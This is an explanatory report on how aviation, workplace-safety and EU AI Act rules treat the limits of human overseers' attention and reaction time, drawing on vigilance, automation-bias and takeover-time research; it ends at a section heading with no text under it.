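# Why rules for AI oversight discount the limits of human attention and reaction

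## What does it mean for a rule to discount a human limit?

In human oversight of AI, a person (the overseer) watches an AI system or reviews its output, and corrects or stops the system when it goes wrong. Lawmakers like this arrangement. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), a law review article on how the law treats overseers, cites a count of more than forty US government policies that require some human oversight of, or involvement in, algorithmic decisions. But an overseer's attention wanders, and reactions take time. Regulators have well-tried ways of dealing with the limits of machines, and it is less clear that they deal with human limits in the same way.

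Two American aviation rules serve as examples here, and the first concerns the strength of aircraft. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, starts from the heaviest load an airliner's structure is expected to meet in service, called the limit load, and multiplies it by 1.5. The FAA's *Strength and deformation* (2010) requires the structure to bear this larger load for at least three seconds without failing, and the manufacturer must show compliance for each critical loading condition. If the limit load on a wing is 100 tonnes, the wing must survive 150, and one that breaks at 140 does not comply. The same factor applies to small aeroplanes. In the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, *Structural Loads* requires the manufacturer to use the factor in calculating loads, and *Structural Performance* requires the structure to support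 the result.

The other rule, in the eCFR's *Right-of-way rules*, requires each person operating an aircraft to stay vigilant, whenever the weather permits, "so as to see and avoid other aircraft". Pilots call this see-and-avoid. The rule includes no figure for how much sky a pilot can search, or for how long a pilot needs to spot an approaching aircraft and turn away. It does not require anyone to show that pilots can do this, or to change the aircraft or the task if they cannot.

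The comparison is a little unfair, because the rule on strength governs how manufacturers build, while the rule on vigilance governs how pilots behave and wouldn't be expected to specify cockpit design. Another rule might address the limit that see-and-avoid leaves alone, for instance by requiring equipment that warns of nearby traffic, so one has to look at everything that governs the same task, including the technical standards and guidance that sit below the law. A rule maker discounts a human limit by attaching no consequence to it beyond asking the person to do better. This is narrower than being unaware of the limit or denying it. An order to be vigilant doesn't deny that vigilance lapses, since there would be little point in giving the order if people were always vigilant without it.

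### What an overseer has to do

Human factors is the study of how people's abilities and limits affect how safely and how well systems work. Under the definition adopted by the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), the profession applies its knowledge to design to improve people's well-being and the performance of the whole system. The FAA's definition is wider and covers procedures, training and personnel management as well as equipment. A regulator that responds to a human limit with a training course can therefore fairly call that human factors work.

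An overseer has to notice that something is wrong, judge what it is and whether it calls for action, and act before the harm occurs. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) treats detecting failures as the condition for everything else, but an overseer who detects a failure can still fail at either of the other two tasks. Fuel injection in a car runs too fast for anyone to step in, however well they understand it. Code that a language model writes for a large software system is hard to judge, because even the people who develop that software often do not know what a change will do. The paper concludes that having a human in the loop does not demonstrate meaningful supervision. The developer has to make the case that supervision is meaningful for each system and each risk.

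The person's role also matters. Some AI systems only advise. For example, a hospital program warns that a patient may be developing sepsis, and a doctor decides what to do. Other systems propose an action and wait for a person to approve or reject it, which is the usual picture of a "human in the loop". Crootof and colleagues define the term as an individual involved in a single, particular algorithmic decision. They say most regulators think of human involvement this way, but that this is misleading because people affect such systems in many other ways. A "human on the loop" watches a system that acts by itself and intervenes if necessary. By 2016, more than thirty states had air-defence systems with such a mode, according to a report that Crootof and colleagues cite.

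The doctor can examine the patient as well as read the program's output. An official who approves proposals one after another may have only the output to go on, and where the system leaves no real room for a refusal, Manheim and Homewood see only a veneer of oversight over an automated process. The person on the loop may have nothing to do for hours, then have to complete all three tasks in whatever time the machine allows. These positions overlap, and designers sometimes let the same person move between them, but a limit that hardly affects someone taking a program's advice can be decisive for someone monitoring a machine.

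Some people in the loop are there for reasons other than catching errors. Crootof and colleagues distinguish nine roles, including giving reasons for a decision, protecting the dignity of those it affects and taking the blame. Inattention matters less for some of these roles. If a legislature requires a human judge to pass sentence because it believes a defendant is owed one, the judge's reaction speed is irrelevant. The question of whether a rule discounts human limits arises when the rule relies on a person to correct the system.

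### Why training and warnings rank last

Safety engineers have long ranked remedies in order of preference. *Hierarchy of Controls*, from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, sets out five levels. If a print shop uses a toxic solvent, the best remedy is to change the process so that it needs no solvent (elimination). The next best is a safer ink (substitution), followed by ventilation or a barrier (engineering controls). Administrative controls, which include training, rest breaks and limits on who may enter, rank fourth, and protective equipment such as respirators ranks last.

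NIOSH's reason for the order is that the top three levels work "without significant human interaction", whereas the bottom two need continuing effort from workers and their supervisors. A ventilator protects a tired or new worker as well as anybody else. A training course leaves the solvent in the air and protects workers only when they remember what they learned and act on it. Warnings have the same weakness, because someone must notice the warning, believe it and respond. AcqNotes' *System Safety Precedence*, a guide to US military practice, lists human error and staff turnover as the drawbacks of procedures and training.

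Some standards turn this preference into something close to a prohibition when the stakes are high. The US military's system-safety standard ranks signs, procedures, training and protective gear below design changes, engineered devices and warning devices. It also says developers should avoid using these lower-ranked measures as the only protection against catastrophic or critical hazards, according to the passage quoted in AcqNotes' *Element 4 Identify and Document Risk Mitigation Measures*. The EU's 2023 Machinery Regulation, as reproduced by the compliance website Certifico, requires makers of machinery to apply the principles of safe design "in the order given", starting with eliminating the hazard.

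Human oversight is a work practice, so it counts as an administrative control, near the bottom of the hierarchy of controls. A rule that responds to an overseer's lapses with more training supports one low-ranking measure with another. The trade magazine Safety+Health gives an example of how this happens. A worker suffers minor harm while taking a sample, and the investigators look into training, protective equipment and the details of the sampling station, but not whether the worker needed to take the sample at all.

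NIOSH calls the ranking an order of general effectiveness, allows that the lower measures can work, and wants workers trained to use the higher ones. The five levels also do not quite separate measures by whether they change what the person has to do, which is what matters for human limits. Administrative controls include some measures that do change the task, such as job rotation and slower production lines. A cap on working hours belongs on that level too, though it is very different from a reminder to stay awake.

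### From pilot error to design error

The idea that a human mistake may call for a change in the machine owes much to military aviation in the 1940s. Roscoe (1997) tells the story, partly from memory, in *The Adolescence of Engineering Psychology*. In 1943 Alphonse Chapanis, then the only psychologist at Wright Field, an air base in Ohio, had to find out why crews of P-47s, B-17s and B-25s so often retracted the wheels after landing when they meant to retract the flaps. The term "pilot error" was appearing more and more often in accident reports. Chapanis saw that the wheel and flap controls were side by side and were mostly identical switches or nearly identical levers. On the C-47 the two controls were farther apart and worked differently, and copilots never made the mistake. The remedy was to put a small rubber-tyred wheel on the end of the wheel control and a wedge on the end of the flap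 control, and the mistake stopped on the modified aircraft.

The comparison with the C-47 makes this persuasive, because crews from the same service, presumably with similar training, made the error in some cockpits and not in others. Carelessness can hardly be the whole explanation. Still, Roscoe gives no counts, and "never" is a strong word to use when recalling events from half a century earlier.

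Paul Fitts and R. E. Jones, who worked at the same base, left better evidence. Their *Psychological Aspects of Instrument Display* (1947), written for the Aero Medical Laboratory, draws on 270 anonymous accounts of errors in reading instruments, from pilots who had made the error or seen it made. In 36 of them, or 13 per cent, the pilot misread the altimeter by 1,000 feet. In another 47, the pilot read an indication in reverse, so the correction made matters worse. In only 11 did the pilot forget to check an instrument. Fitts and Jones concluded that such errors "are not confined to any single class or group of pilots" or to any level of experience, and that proper design should make it possible to eliminate most of them. In the same year they also studied 460 errors in operating controls, and The Mobility Forum's *How Psychologists Helped Make Today's Planes Safer* (2022) presents that study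 as a continuation of Chapanis's work.

People sometimes infer too much from these findings. The percentages describe a collection of stories that pilots chose to tell, and don't measure how often errors occur per flight. Experienced pilots made these mistakes too, which is a reason to doubt that training could eliminate them, but they may have made them less often than beginners. Fitts and Jones warned that redesign would have to wait for a great deal of research, and they sent their report to the officers in charge of pilot selection and training as well as to the engineers. When *Fitts and Jones' Analysis of Pilot Error* (1989) adapted the same questions to the use of cars and computers, the categories for control errors carried over better than those for reading instruments.

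The remedy for controls that are easy to confuse did become law. US rules for airliners now prescribe the general shapes of cockpit control knobs and include a drawing, according to *Cockpit control knob shape*, CustomsMobile's reprint of the regulation. *JAR 25.777* (2022), a European airworthiness text that the FAA keeps, requires the flap control to be an adequate distance behind the landing-gear control and the knobs to be "so shaped as to prevent confusion".

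Designers can keep people from mixing up two levers by making the levers different, but no equally obvious design change keeps people from failing to watch. That problem has grown with automation. The FAA's *Technical Discipline* observes that automation on the flight deck has removed some kinds of pilot error and introduced others. Roscoe reports that designers had concluded, from the common observation that people are "poor watchkeepers", that machines should monitor people rather than the reverse. Human oversight of AI returns people to the role of monitoring machines.

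### Three questions for any rule

Three questions distinguish a rule that builds around a human limit from one that does not.

1. Does the rule state the human limit as a number or a testable condition?
2. Must anyone show that the people concerned meet it?
3. If they do not, must the task or the machine change?

If the answer to all three questions is no, the rule relies on diligence, meaning that people must be attentive, aware or trained while the task and the machine stay the same. See-and-avoid, taken alone, is such a rule. Three yeses make the limit a design constraint: the system must be built around it, and someone can check that it was. The strength rule for airliners gets three yeses if "people" in the questions is replaced with "structure".

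Rules can take account of human limits too. The eCFR's *Cockpit controls* requires a helicopter's controls to move fully and freely when pilots from 5′2″ to 6′0″ tall (about 157 to 183 centimetres) are in the seats. The rule states the range as a number, and the manufacturer has to satisfy the FAA that people within it can work the controls. If they cannot, the manufacturer has to change the cockpit. However, height is one of the easiest human limits to specify, because it can be measured with a tape and stays the same throughout a flight.

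Other rules fall in between. The American rule on knob shapes does not mention a human limit because the regulator has already accounted for it in a drawing of the shapes. The European rule names the limit, confusion, without giving a number, and requires the design to address it. Neither rule relies on diligence, but neither would get a clear yes to all three questions, so it is better to record each answer separately than to force every rule into one of two categories.

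The claim under test is that regulators are inconsistent because they require a design change when a machine has a known limit, but mostly ask for diligence when a person has a comparably serious one. Crootof and colleagues describe one way this could happen, in which policymakers worry about what an algorithm cannot do, add a person to make up for it, and overlook the problems created by combining the two. They call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at".

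The claim would be weaker if many rules treated human limits as design constraints, especially if they covered attention and reaction time as well as physical limits such as the length of pilots' legs. Some existing rules may do this. The same article presents the regulation of railroads, nuclear reactors and medical devices as successes in governing people and machines together, and the FAA describes setting measurable human-performance targets for new air traffic control capabilities.

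The claim could also fail if regulators rely on human diligence to manage the limits of machines too, and to some extent they do. Metal weakens with age, and the eCFR's *Structural Performance* lets manufacturers of small aeroplanes address that danger with inspections by people. But for the highest category of these aeroplanes, the procedures must be capable of detecting damage before it could lead to structural failure, which is a stricter requirement than see-and-avoid places on a pilot's lookout.

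Finally, the contrast might be real without regulators being at fault. An unreliable overseer may be better than any feasible alternative, or a human limit may vary too much between people and times of day for any single number to be accurate. And asking for diligence would be a good response to lapses of attention if effort, training or warnings could prevent them.

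## Can effort, training or warnings fix lapses of attention?

Research on lapses of attention began with people who were already trained and motivated. During the Second World War, British airmen on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for the small blips that revealed German submarines. The longer they watched, the more blips they missed. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a US National Academies book about tank crews, describes their training as extensive and their motivation as obvious. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem.

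### Watching for something that rarely happens

Mackworth replaced the radar screen with a dial, in an experiment now known as the clock test. For two hours, volunteers watched a pointer move round the dial in regular steps and had to report its occasional double steps. In the results he published in 1948, detection fell by about 10 per cent in the first half hour and more gradually after that. Psychologists use the term "vigilance decrement" for this decline in the detection of rare signals as a watch goes on. Later experimenters found it in many other tasks. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, the decline is usually complete 20 to 35 minutes into the watch, and at least half of it comes in the first 15.

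Mackworth also found that a telephone call in the middle of the session, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decrement. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, a review of 75 years of this research, report that urging volunteers to be especially attentive had no effect. On its own, the see-and-avoid rule gives pilots only this kind of urging. People in an experiment are probably trying already, so the result suggests that a reminder adds little for someone who is trying, though it might still help someone who has stopped.

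*Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful*, a 2008 paper by Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews, disputes the view that watching is easy and that people fail at it out of boredom. Older studies collected in *Vigilance and Target Detection* support them. In one, Frankenhaeuser and colleagues compared a hectic task of buttons, levers and pedals with three hours of watching for changes in the brightness of a light, and the volunteers' stress hormones rose in both. On a workload questionnaire developed at NASA, people rate watching near the top of the scale, generally above mental arithmetic and grammatical reasoning. In another study, volunteers' reports of fatigue rose by 120 per cent over a 40-minute watch. If watching is already this demanding, people cannot keep up any extra effort for long. Klein and Feltmate describe an experiment in which jumping spiders also showed the decrement,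 and another in which caffeine reduced it.

Psychologists disagree about what goes wrong during a watch, and the remedy depends on the answer. Watchers may become more reluctant to report, so that they flag fewer faulty cases (a lower hit rate) and also fewer sound ones (a lower false-alarm rate). They may get worse at telling the two apart, or they may stop looking for a while and flag nothing. Reluctance should be the easiest of these to correct. In 1978 the psychologist Craig reanalysed 30 published studies and found that watchers tend to expect more signals at first than actually come, then report less often to match what they see. If so, more frequent signals, or an occasional artificial one, should keep them reporting. If watchers are instead getting worse at telling faulty cases from sound ones, the signals need to be clearer.

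Reviewers in the 1970s thought that watchers' growing reluctance to report signals explained most of the decrement. In 1995 See and colleagues reviewed 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found a loss of discrimination in the great majority. Thomson and colleagues objected in 2016 that watchers in modern experiments make so few false alarms that the rate cannot fall further, so growing reluctance shows up only as missed signals and looks like a loss of discrimination. In 2021 McCarley and Yamani used a method meant to separate the causes, and found evidence of growing reluctance, loss of discrimination and lapses of attention in the same data. Klein and Feltmate accept that some measured losses of discrimination are artefacts but see no good reason to dismiss them all. Rule makers first need to know that people miss more signals as time goes on, which none of these researchers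 disputes.

### Watching a machine that usually works

Mackworth's volunteers had no machine to help them. People who oversee automation are also prone to what researchers call automation complacency, which means checking an automated system less because it usually works. In 1993 Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had volunteers carry out several flight tasks at once, one of them automated. After about 20 minutes, volunteers whose automation was equally reliable throughout were substantially worse at noticing its failures than those whose automation varied in reliability.

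The word is a little unfair. In the same experiment, people whose only task was to monitor the automation detected its failures very efficiently, whether or not its reliability varied, so the failures were evidently visible. People who had other work to do gave that work their attention, and they had some reason to do so after watching a machine perform steadily for 20 minutes. Giving the overseer nothing else to do doesn't fully solve the problem, because Mackworth's volunteers had no other task in the clock test and still missed double steps. Concentrating on one task probably helps most when failures are fairly frequent and easy to see. An overseer with a single task and very few failures to catch is in the same position as Mackworth's volunteers.

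In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka measured how an unreliable aid affects its user. Eighty students each flew eight short simulated flights. They used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching four gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge went into the red or their aircraft passed a marked point. Half also had an automated aid that announced each event and recommended a response. Skitka warned these students that the aid could be wrong and told them that the gauges and map were always right.

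The aid failed to announce six of 100 events. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students who had never had one missed 0.18. For another six events, the aid gave a recommendation that contradicted the gauges or the map. Students followed it 3.92 times out of six on average, and nearly a quarter of them followed it every time. Skitka calls missing an event an omission error and following bad advice a commission error. Both are forms of automation bias, in which people follow an automated output, or fail to act without one, instead of checking for themselves.

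In Skitka's study, the aid still improved students' overall performance. Students with it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, against 84 for the others, because they did much better on the 88 events that the aid got right. But an overseer is there for the other 12 events, and on those the aided students avoided error less than half the time. A regulator who looked only at the totals would miss this and conclude that the person and the machine worked well together.

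### Bainbridge's argument

Ten years before the complacency experiment, Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why automation would make the human part of the work harder. Bainbridge was a British psychologist who wrote about industrial process control.

1. Designers automate a process partly because they regard the operator as unreliable. They automate what they can and leave the operator with whatever they could not work out how to automate.
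2. What remains is an odd assortment of tasks, as Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020) explains, and losing the easy parts of a job can make the hard parts harder. Two of the leftover tasks are to monitor the automation and to take over when it fails.
3. People cannot monitor well for long when little happens, as Mackworth had shown. The designer therefore adds an automatic alarm, and someone has to notice if the alarm stops working.
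4. Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without use. It also requires an up-to-date picture of what the process is doing, which operators build up by controlling it. An operator who has only been watching has neither, and must take over at a moment when something unusual is happening.
5. If the designer installed a computer because it makes better or faster decisions than a person, the person is badly placed to check those decisions as they are made.

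The more reliable the automation is, the less practice its operators get, so the most successful systems may need the most spending on operator training. Bainbridge also considered the traditional method of making operators keep a log so that they stay attentive, but objected that people can copy down readings without taking them in.

This is an argument rather than an experiment, and some of its steps have more support than others. The third rests on a finding that others have replicated many times. The fourth depends on how often the operator practises, which an employer can change with simulators or regular periods of manual control. Bainbridge did not recommend removing the operator. Much of the paper is about ways to ease the problems, including computer support for people who still make decisions themselves.

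A reply, *The ironies of human factors* (2025), accepts the first irony, that more advanced automation makes the operator's contribution more crucial, and uses it to criticize human factors specialists. It contends that they treat variation in human performance as a liability to eliminate or control, when few of their own solutions would work without it. An operator who departs from the procedure may be the one who saves the plant, which is a good reason not to prescribe everything an overseer does. That freedom doesn't help with a lapse of attention, though, because an overseer who hasn't noticed a problem can't adapt to it.

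### What instructions and training achieve

Skitka's next experiment tested the remedies that rule makers tend to choose. It used the same simulation with 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs, and this time everyone had the aid. The experimenters told some students that they could check the aid's directives against the gauges and map, and told others that they must. A further group received the same order, along with an explanation that relying too much on such aids leads to omission and commission errors, and advice on how to avoid them. Half of the students also saw the word "Verify" next to every directive.

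| Remedy | Following bad advice | Missing what the aid missed |
|---|---|---|
| Order to check every directive | No reliable change (3.31 errors out of 6, against 3.84 with ordinary training) | No reliable change |
| Explanation of both kinds of error | Fell to 2.59 out of 6 | No reliable change |
| "Verify" beside each directive | No reliable change | No reliable change |
| A second crew member | No reliable change | No reliable change |

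The explanation took only a few minutes and cut commission errors by about a third. But students who had just heard about the error still made it in more than 40 per cent of the cases where they could. None of the remedies affected omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six. Skitka and colleagues later published the crew experiment in *Automation bias and errors* (2000), with the same conclusion about training and crews.

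A plausible reason for the difference between the two kinds of error is that a bad directive at least gives the person an occasion to check, and someone who knows about automation bias may take it. When the aid fails to announce an event, nothing prompts a check, and only a person who has been watching the gauges all along will catch it. Trainers can tell people to keep watching, but people then have to do it for the whole flight, which is the problem Mackworth studied.

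These results come from students who had practised for five minutes, and Skitka tested the training immediately after giving it. There were only 48 crews of each size and their scores varied widely, so a second person could have prevented half an error out of six without the difference showing up in the results. The co-pilots also had multiplication problems to do. Older research on pairs and teams of watchers is mixed. *Vigilance and Target Detection* lists five studies in which teams detected more than a lone watcher, one in which they did no better, and one in which they did worse. In one experiment, a colleague helped only when that colleague could see how well the watcher was doing. Requiring two overseers therefore doesn't guarantee twice the attention.

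Professional pilots have more training than students and more to lose. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested how pilots who fly with modern computerised cockpits handled airline-style automation failures. They made some of the pilots accountable for their performance, but this made no significant difference. Pilots who said afterwards that they felt accountable did double-check the automation more and make fewer errors. However, this finding comes from an analysis after the fact, and careful pilots may simply be more likely to say that they feel accountable. It is much less clear that a rule can make people feel accountable than that it can hold them accountable.

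People seem to check an aid more carefully once they have seen it fail. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) trained 24 people to run a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who saw the aid fail during training later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than the others did, but this did not rule out commission errors when the aid gave a wrong diagnosis. The sample was small, but the result fits with Skitka's first experiment, where students who thought their aid had given more faulty directives made fewer errors.

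Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed this field in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). They concluded that experts as well as novices show complacency, that simple practice does not overcome it, and that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. Partial improvement is still possible, since Skitka's explanation reduced commission errors and Bahner's training made people check more, though Bahner and colleagues did not show that it reduced errors. Training is therefore a reasonable requirement if a rule needs overseers to be somewhat better than they would otherwise be, but these experiments give no ground for relying on training when a system is safe only if the overseer catches nearly everything.

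### Changing the task instead

Remedies that change the task have a better record. Mackworth's half-hour break was one, and much shorter breaks can work. Klein and Feltmate describe a 1958 experiment by Jenkins in which a 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced both missed signals and the slowing of responses. Johnson and McMenemy had US soldiers stand simulated sentry duty for three hours, found that they became slower to spot targets, and suggested a limit of one hour or less. Such a limit is a work practice, so it ranks low in the hierarchy of controls, but it differs from an order to stay alert because an inspector can check whether the employer kept to it.

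People also detect signals better when the signals are stronger, stay visible for longer (up to about four seconds), or come as sound and light together. Showing the normal reading on the display for reference also helps, because people don't have to remember it. Making the task busier has less predictable effects. Adams and colleagues gave people between six and 36 sources to watch and found little or no decline in performance over several hours, although the watchers missed many signals throughout. When Jerison asked people to watch three displays at once, detection began to fall from the first signal.

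Some kinds of training help because they change what the person practises instead of relying on good intentions. Fisk and Schneider drilled volunteers over several hundred trials until they detected a signal automatically, and the decrement disappeared. This is the strongest result in favour of training, and *Vigilance and Target Detection* treats it as such. But the volunteers knew what they were looking for, and an overseer whose system can go wrong in ways nobody has listed has no single signal to practise on. Feedback on performance also helps, as long as someone knows which cases were faulty. People who train with frequent signals go on detecting more when signals become rarer, which is one argument for slipping known errors into an overseer's normal work.

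How useful a warning is depends on what triggers it. The "Verify" prompt appeared with every directive, good or bad, so it didn't help people tell which ones to doubt. An alarm that sounds only when a reading is abnormal does show where the problem is, and the person no longer has to watch for that reading. But it can't help with a fault that the machine fails to detect, and when too many alarms sound at once, the person has to search for the ones that matter. After an abnormality in a nuclear plant, scores of lights and warnings may come on, and only a few of them help to diagnose the fault.

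### How long it takes to regain control

An overseer who notices a problem still needs time to act. Takeover time is the time a person needs to regain control after automation hands it back or fails, and the best-studied case is the driver of an automated car. *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies. The mean takeover time was about 2.7 seconds, but the averages from individual experiments ranged from less than one second to almost 20. Drivers took longer if they were holding a phone or looking at another task. They were faster in urgent situations, when the request came as a sound or a vibration, and when they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment. So practice and warnings help here. Takeover times also varied more between drivers in the studies with slower averages.

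A mean takeover time of 2.7 seconds is a poor guide to how much time a rule should allow. Suppose, for illustration, that takeover times have that mean, a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds and the long slow tail typical of reaction times (a lognormal distribution). About 40 per cent of drivers would then need more than 2.7 seconds, one in 20 would need more than 5.5, and one in 100 would need more than nearly eight. At 120 kilometres an hour, a car covers 90 metres in 2.7 seconds and more than 260 in eight. A takeover rule should therefore allow for slow drivers, just as engineers design a wing for more than its average load.

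Even the slowest measured reaction times may be too short. Researchers usually stop timing when the driver first uses the wheel or pedals, but a driver can brake before understanding what is happening. Drivers in a simulator also know that researchers are studying them, which may make them more alert. Long quiet periods could make it even harder to respond. In a laboratory study of sustained attention by Krulewitz and colleagues, people who moved suddenly from a slow stream of events to a fast one detected fewer signals than people who had worked at the fast rate throughout.

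### From the laboratory to the job

These findings matter to regulators only if they hold at work, and researchers have argued about that since the 1960s. Experimenters need false alarms to measure properly how well people tell signals from other events, so some designed tasks that produce more. Jerison objected that real watchers make few false alarms, and that forcing them might remove the feature that makes the task worth studying. Klein and Feltmate themselves urge caution in applying such experiments to workplaces that do not resemble them.

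That caution applies especially to the numbers. A volunteer's attention flagging after 20 minutes in front of a dial doesn't justify a 20-minute limit in a rule for hospital staff. But there is evidence that the problem itself exists outside the laboratory. The research began with a failure among working radar crews, who had far more at stake than any volunteer, and the soldiers on simulated sentry duty slowed down while watching a realistic scene. Staying attentive will be easier than in the laboratory in some jobs, which have more variety and more frequent signals, and harder in others, where faults may come months apart.

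Recent writing on AI oversight has begun to treat attention as one part of a larger design. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) cite findings that people overseeing AI also miss wrong outputs or fail to intervene effectively. They argue that oversight needs suitable people, technology and organisation together, including enough time for the work. They also distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, in which someone reviews results over days or weeks and has the system changed, so nobody has to react within seconds. They do not test this framework, so it shows where a designer could relieve the overseer but not by how much.

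The evidence is firm that attention to rare events declines, that people with other work watch a reliable machine less closely, and that urging them to pay attention does little about either problem. Explaining the error partly fixes the tendency to follow bad advice, and experience of the machine's failures makes people check its advice more thoroughly. The decline in attention is also partly fixable, but mostly through breaks, feedback, clearer signals and practice with known signals, which someone has to build into the job. No experiment here shows that telling people to watch harder makes them catch what the machine has silently missed. A person also can't have more time to react than the machine leaves, so if the slowest overseers need eight seconds and the hazard allows three, the only remedies are to change the machine or stop relying on the person.

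## What do AI rules assume about the overseer, and how do overseers perform when tested?

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, names one of these weaknesses, automation bias, in Article 14, which requires human oversight of AI systems classed as high-risk. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, know of no earlier provision of EU law that names a cognitive bias, and automation bias is the only one named in the Act. Lawmakers also knew of some of the evidence. Laux and Ruschemeier quote an opinion in which the European Parliament cited experiments, warned that people may trust an AI system more than their own judgement, and accepted that a human in the loop is not a feasible corrective in every case. The Parliament's remedy was safety by design, together with human oversight based on "appropriate training".

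### Article 14, clause by clause

The Act divides its duties between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. High-risk systems include safety components of regulated products, as well as systems used in sensitive areas such as education, credit scoring and asylum. The European Commission expected them to make up 5 to 15 per cent of AI systems on the EU market.

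In 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI package. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026, marks no change to the article's wording. When the Commission proposed the package in November 2025, it also wanted to postpone the high-risk duties. Those for uses such as credit scoring would move from August 2026 to December 2027 at the latest, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028 at the latest.

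Paragraph 1 of Article 14 requires the provider to design the system, including its interface, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Under paragraph 2, oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, particularly those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, so the overseer is a backstop. Paragraph 3 allows measures that the provider builds into the system, when this is technically feasible, measures that the provider identifies for the deployer to carry out, or both. Article 14 doesn't rank these two kinds of measure, whereas the EU's Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to try safe design first.

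Paragraph 4 lists what the provider must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- "remain aware" of the possible tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
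- intervene, or halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

The article covers noticing, judging and acting, but it gives no figure for how long a person may watch without a break, how many outputs they may review in an hour, or how many errors they must catch. It also doesn't specify how much time the overseer must have to act before harm occurs, so a stop button meets the last item on the list, as worded, whether the overseer has three seconds to press it or thirty.

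Paragraph 5 applies only to remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list. The deployer may not act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where many such systems will presumably operate.

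The deployer's main duty towards overseers, under Article 26(2), is to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support.

| Duty | Does it state a human limit as a number or testable condition? | Must anyone show that overseers meet it? | Must the task or machine change if they do not? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design for effective oversight (14(1)) | No | Arguably, since oversight has to be effective | Yes, in principle |
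| Enable awareness of automation bias (14(4)(b)) | It names the limit but sets no test | Disputed | No |
| Provide a stop button or similar (14(4)(e)) | No | No | No |
| Two-person check (14(5)) | It sets a number of people, not a limit | An inspector can check that two people confirmed the match | The deployer may not act on the match |
| Assign competent, trained overseers (26(2)) | No | The deployer must choose suitable people | No |

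Paragraph 1 comes close to a design constraint rather than relying on diligence, because a provider whose system nobody can oversee effectively ought to have to redesign it. But it doesn't define a measure of "effectively", so AI providers have no target comparable to the specified load an aircraft wing must bear. Technical standards could supply a measure, but the standards bodies had not published any on this point when Laux and Ruschemeier wrote in July 2025.

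The two-person check is the easiest duty to verify, but its value depends on how independent the two people's judgements are. Suppose each person wrongly confirms one false match in five. If their errors are independent, they will both confirm 4 per cent of false matches. If the same persuasive score misleads them both, that figure could rise as high as 20 per cent, at which point the second person adds nothing. In Skitka's flight simulator, where crew members shared an automated aid, a second person made no reliable difference. The requirement to verify separately should help, provided the second person does not see the first one's answer.

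### Awareness as a legal duty

Article 14 makes the provider responsible for enabling overseers to be aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier object that many causes of this bias are outside the provider's control. The provider designs the interface and writes the instructions, but the deployer decides how many cases each person handles, who gets the job, and how managers treat someone who disagrees with the machine. For example, a hospital could encourage reliance on an AI system by doubling the number of scans each radiologist reads in a shift, even if the provider's warnings were excellent. The Act puts the duty on the provider because it follows EU product safety law, which mostly regulates manufacturers.

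Laux and Ruschemeier think Article 26(2) can plausibly be read as extending the duty to deployers, since it would be odd if the law mentioned automation bias but its requirements for overseers' training and support didn't account for it. However, Article 26(2) itself doesn't mention automation bias.

They also see a considerable risk that providers will try to meet the duty merely by putting a paragraph about automation bias in the manual. They think a warning that changes nothing should not be enough, because oversight has to be effective. A lot depends on whether courts agree, because a provider who gave overseers the explanation that Skitka tested would have made them aware of the bias without fixing most of the problem.

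Enforcement is difficult even on the stricter reading, because awareness is a state of mind. Courts do establish states of mind, such as criminal intent, but one wrongly approved output proves little, since a careful overseer might have approved it too. Psychologists usually need many decisions to show a bias, and re-creating the overseer's working conditions in an experiment afterwards would probably be too slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely instead on expert witnesses, who could examine what the overseers were told about the bias and whether the time stamps on their decisions suggest inattention.

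Sometimes there is no agreed right answer to compare the overseer's decision with. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example from Langer and colleagues, in which an AI system selects candidates for job interviews. The provider considers the system fair if every group's selection rate is at least 80 per cent of the highest group's rate. Ten men and ten women apply, and the system picks four men and three women. The women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's, so the system fails, although picking one more woman would have made the rates equal. An overseer might reasonably see nothing wrong, and EU discrimination law relies more on context than on statistics of this kind. Nobody can show that automation bias made the overseer accept a faulty output without first establishing that the output was faulty.

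The cautious wording has some merit. Scientists are still unsure what causes automation bias in many uses of AI, and people also show algorithm aversion, which means trusting an algorithm less than a person even when the algorithm is more accurate. A provider under pressure to prevent automation bias could design an interface that casts doubt on every output, and the deployer and the people it makes decisions about would lose out when overseers rejected good recommendations. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that technical standards refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI, so that providers' duties change as the evidence does. Uncertainty about causes is a good reason not to prescribe one remedy for every system, but a weaker reason for having no measure of results.

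### Rules that count a person's presence

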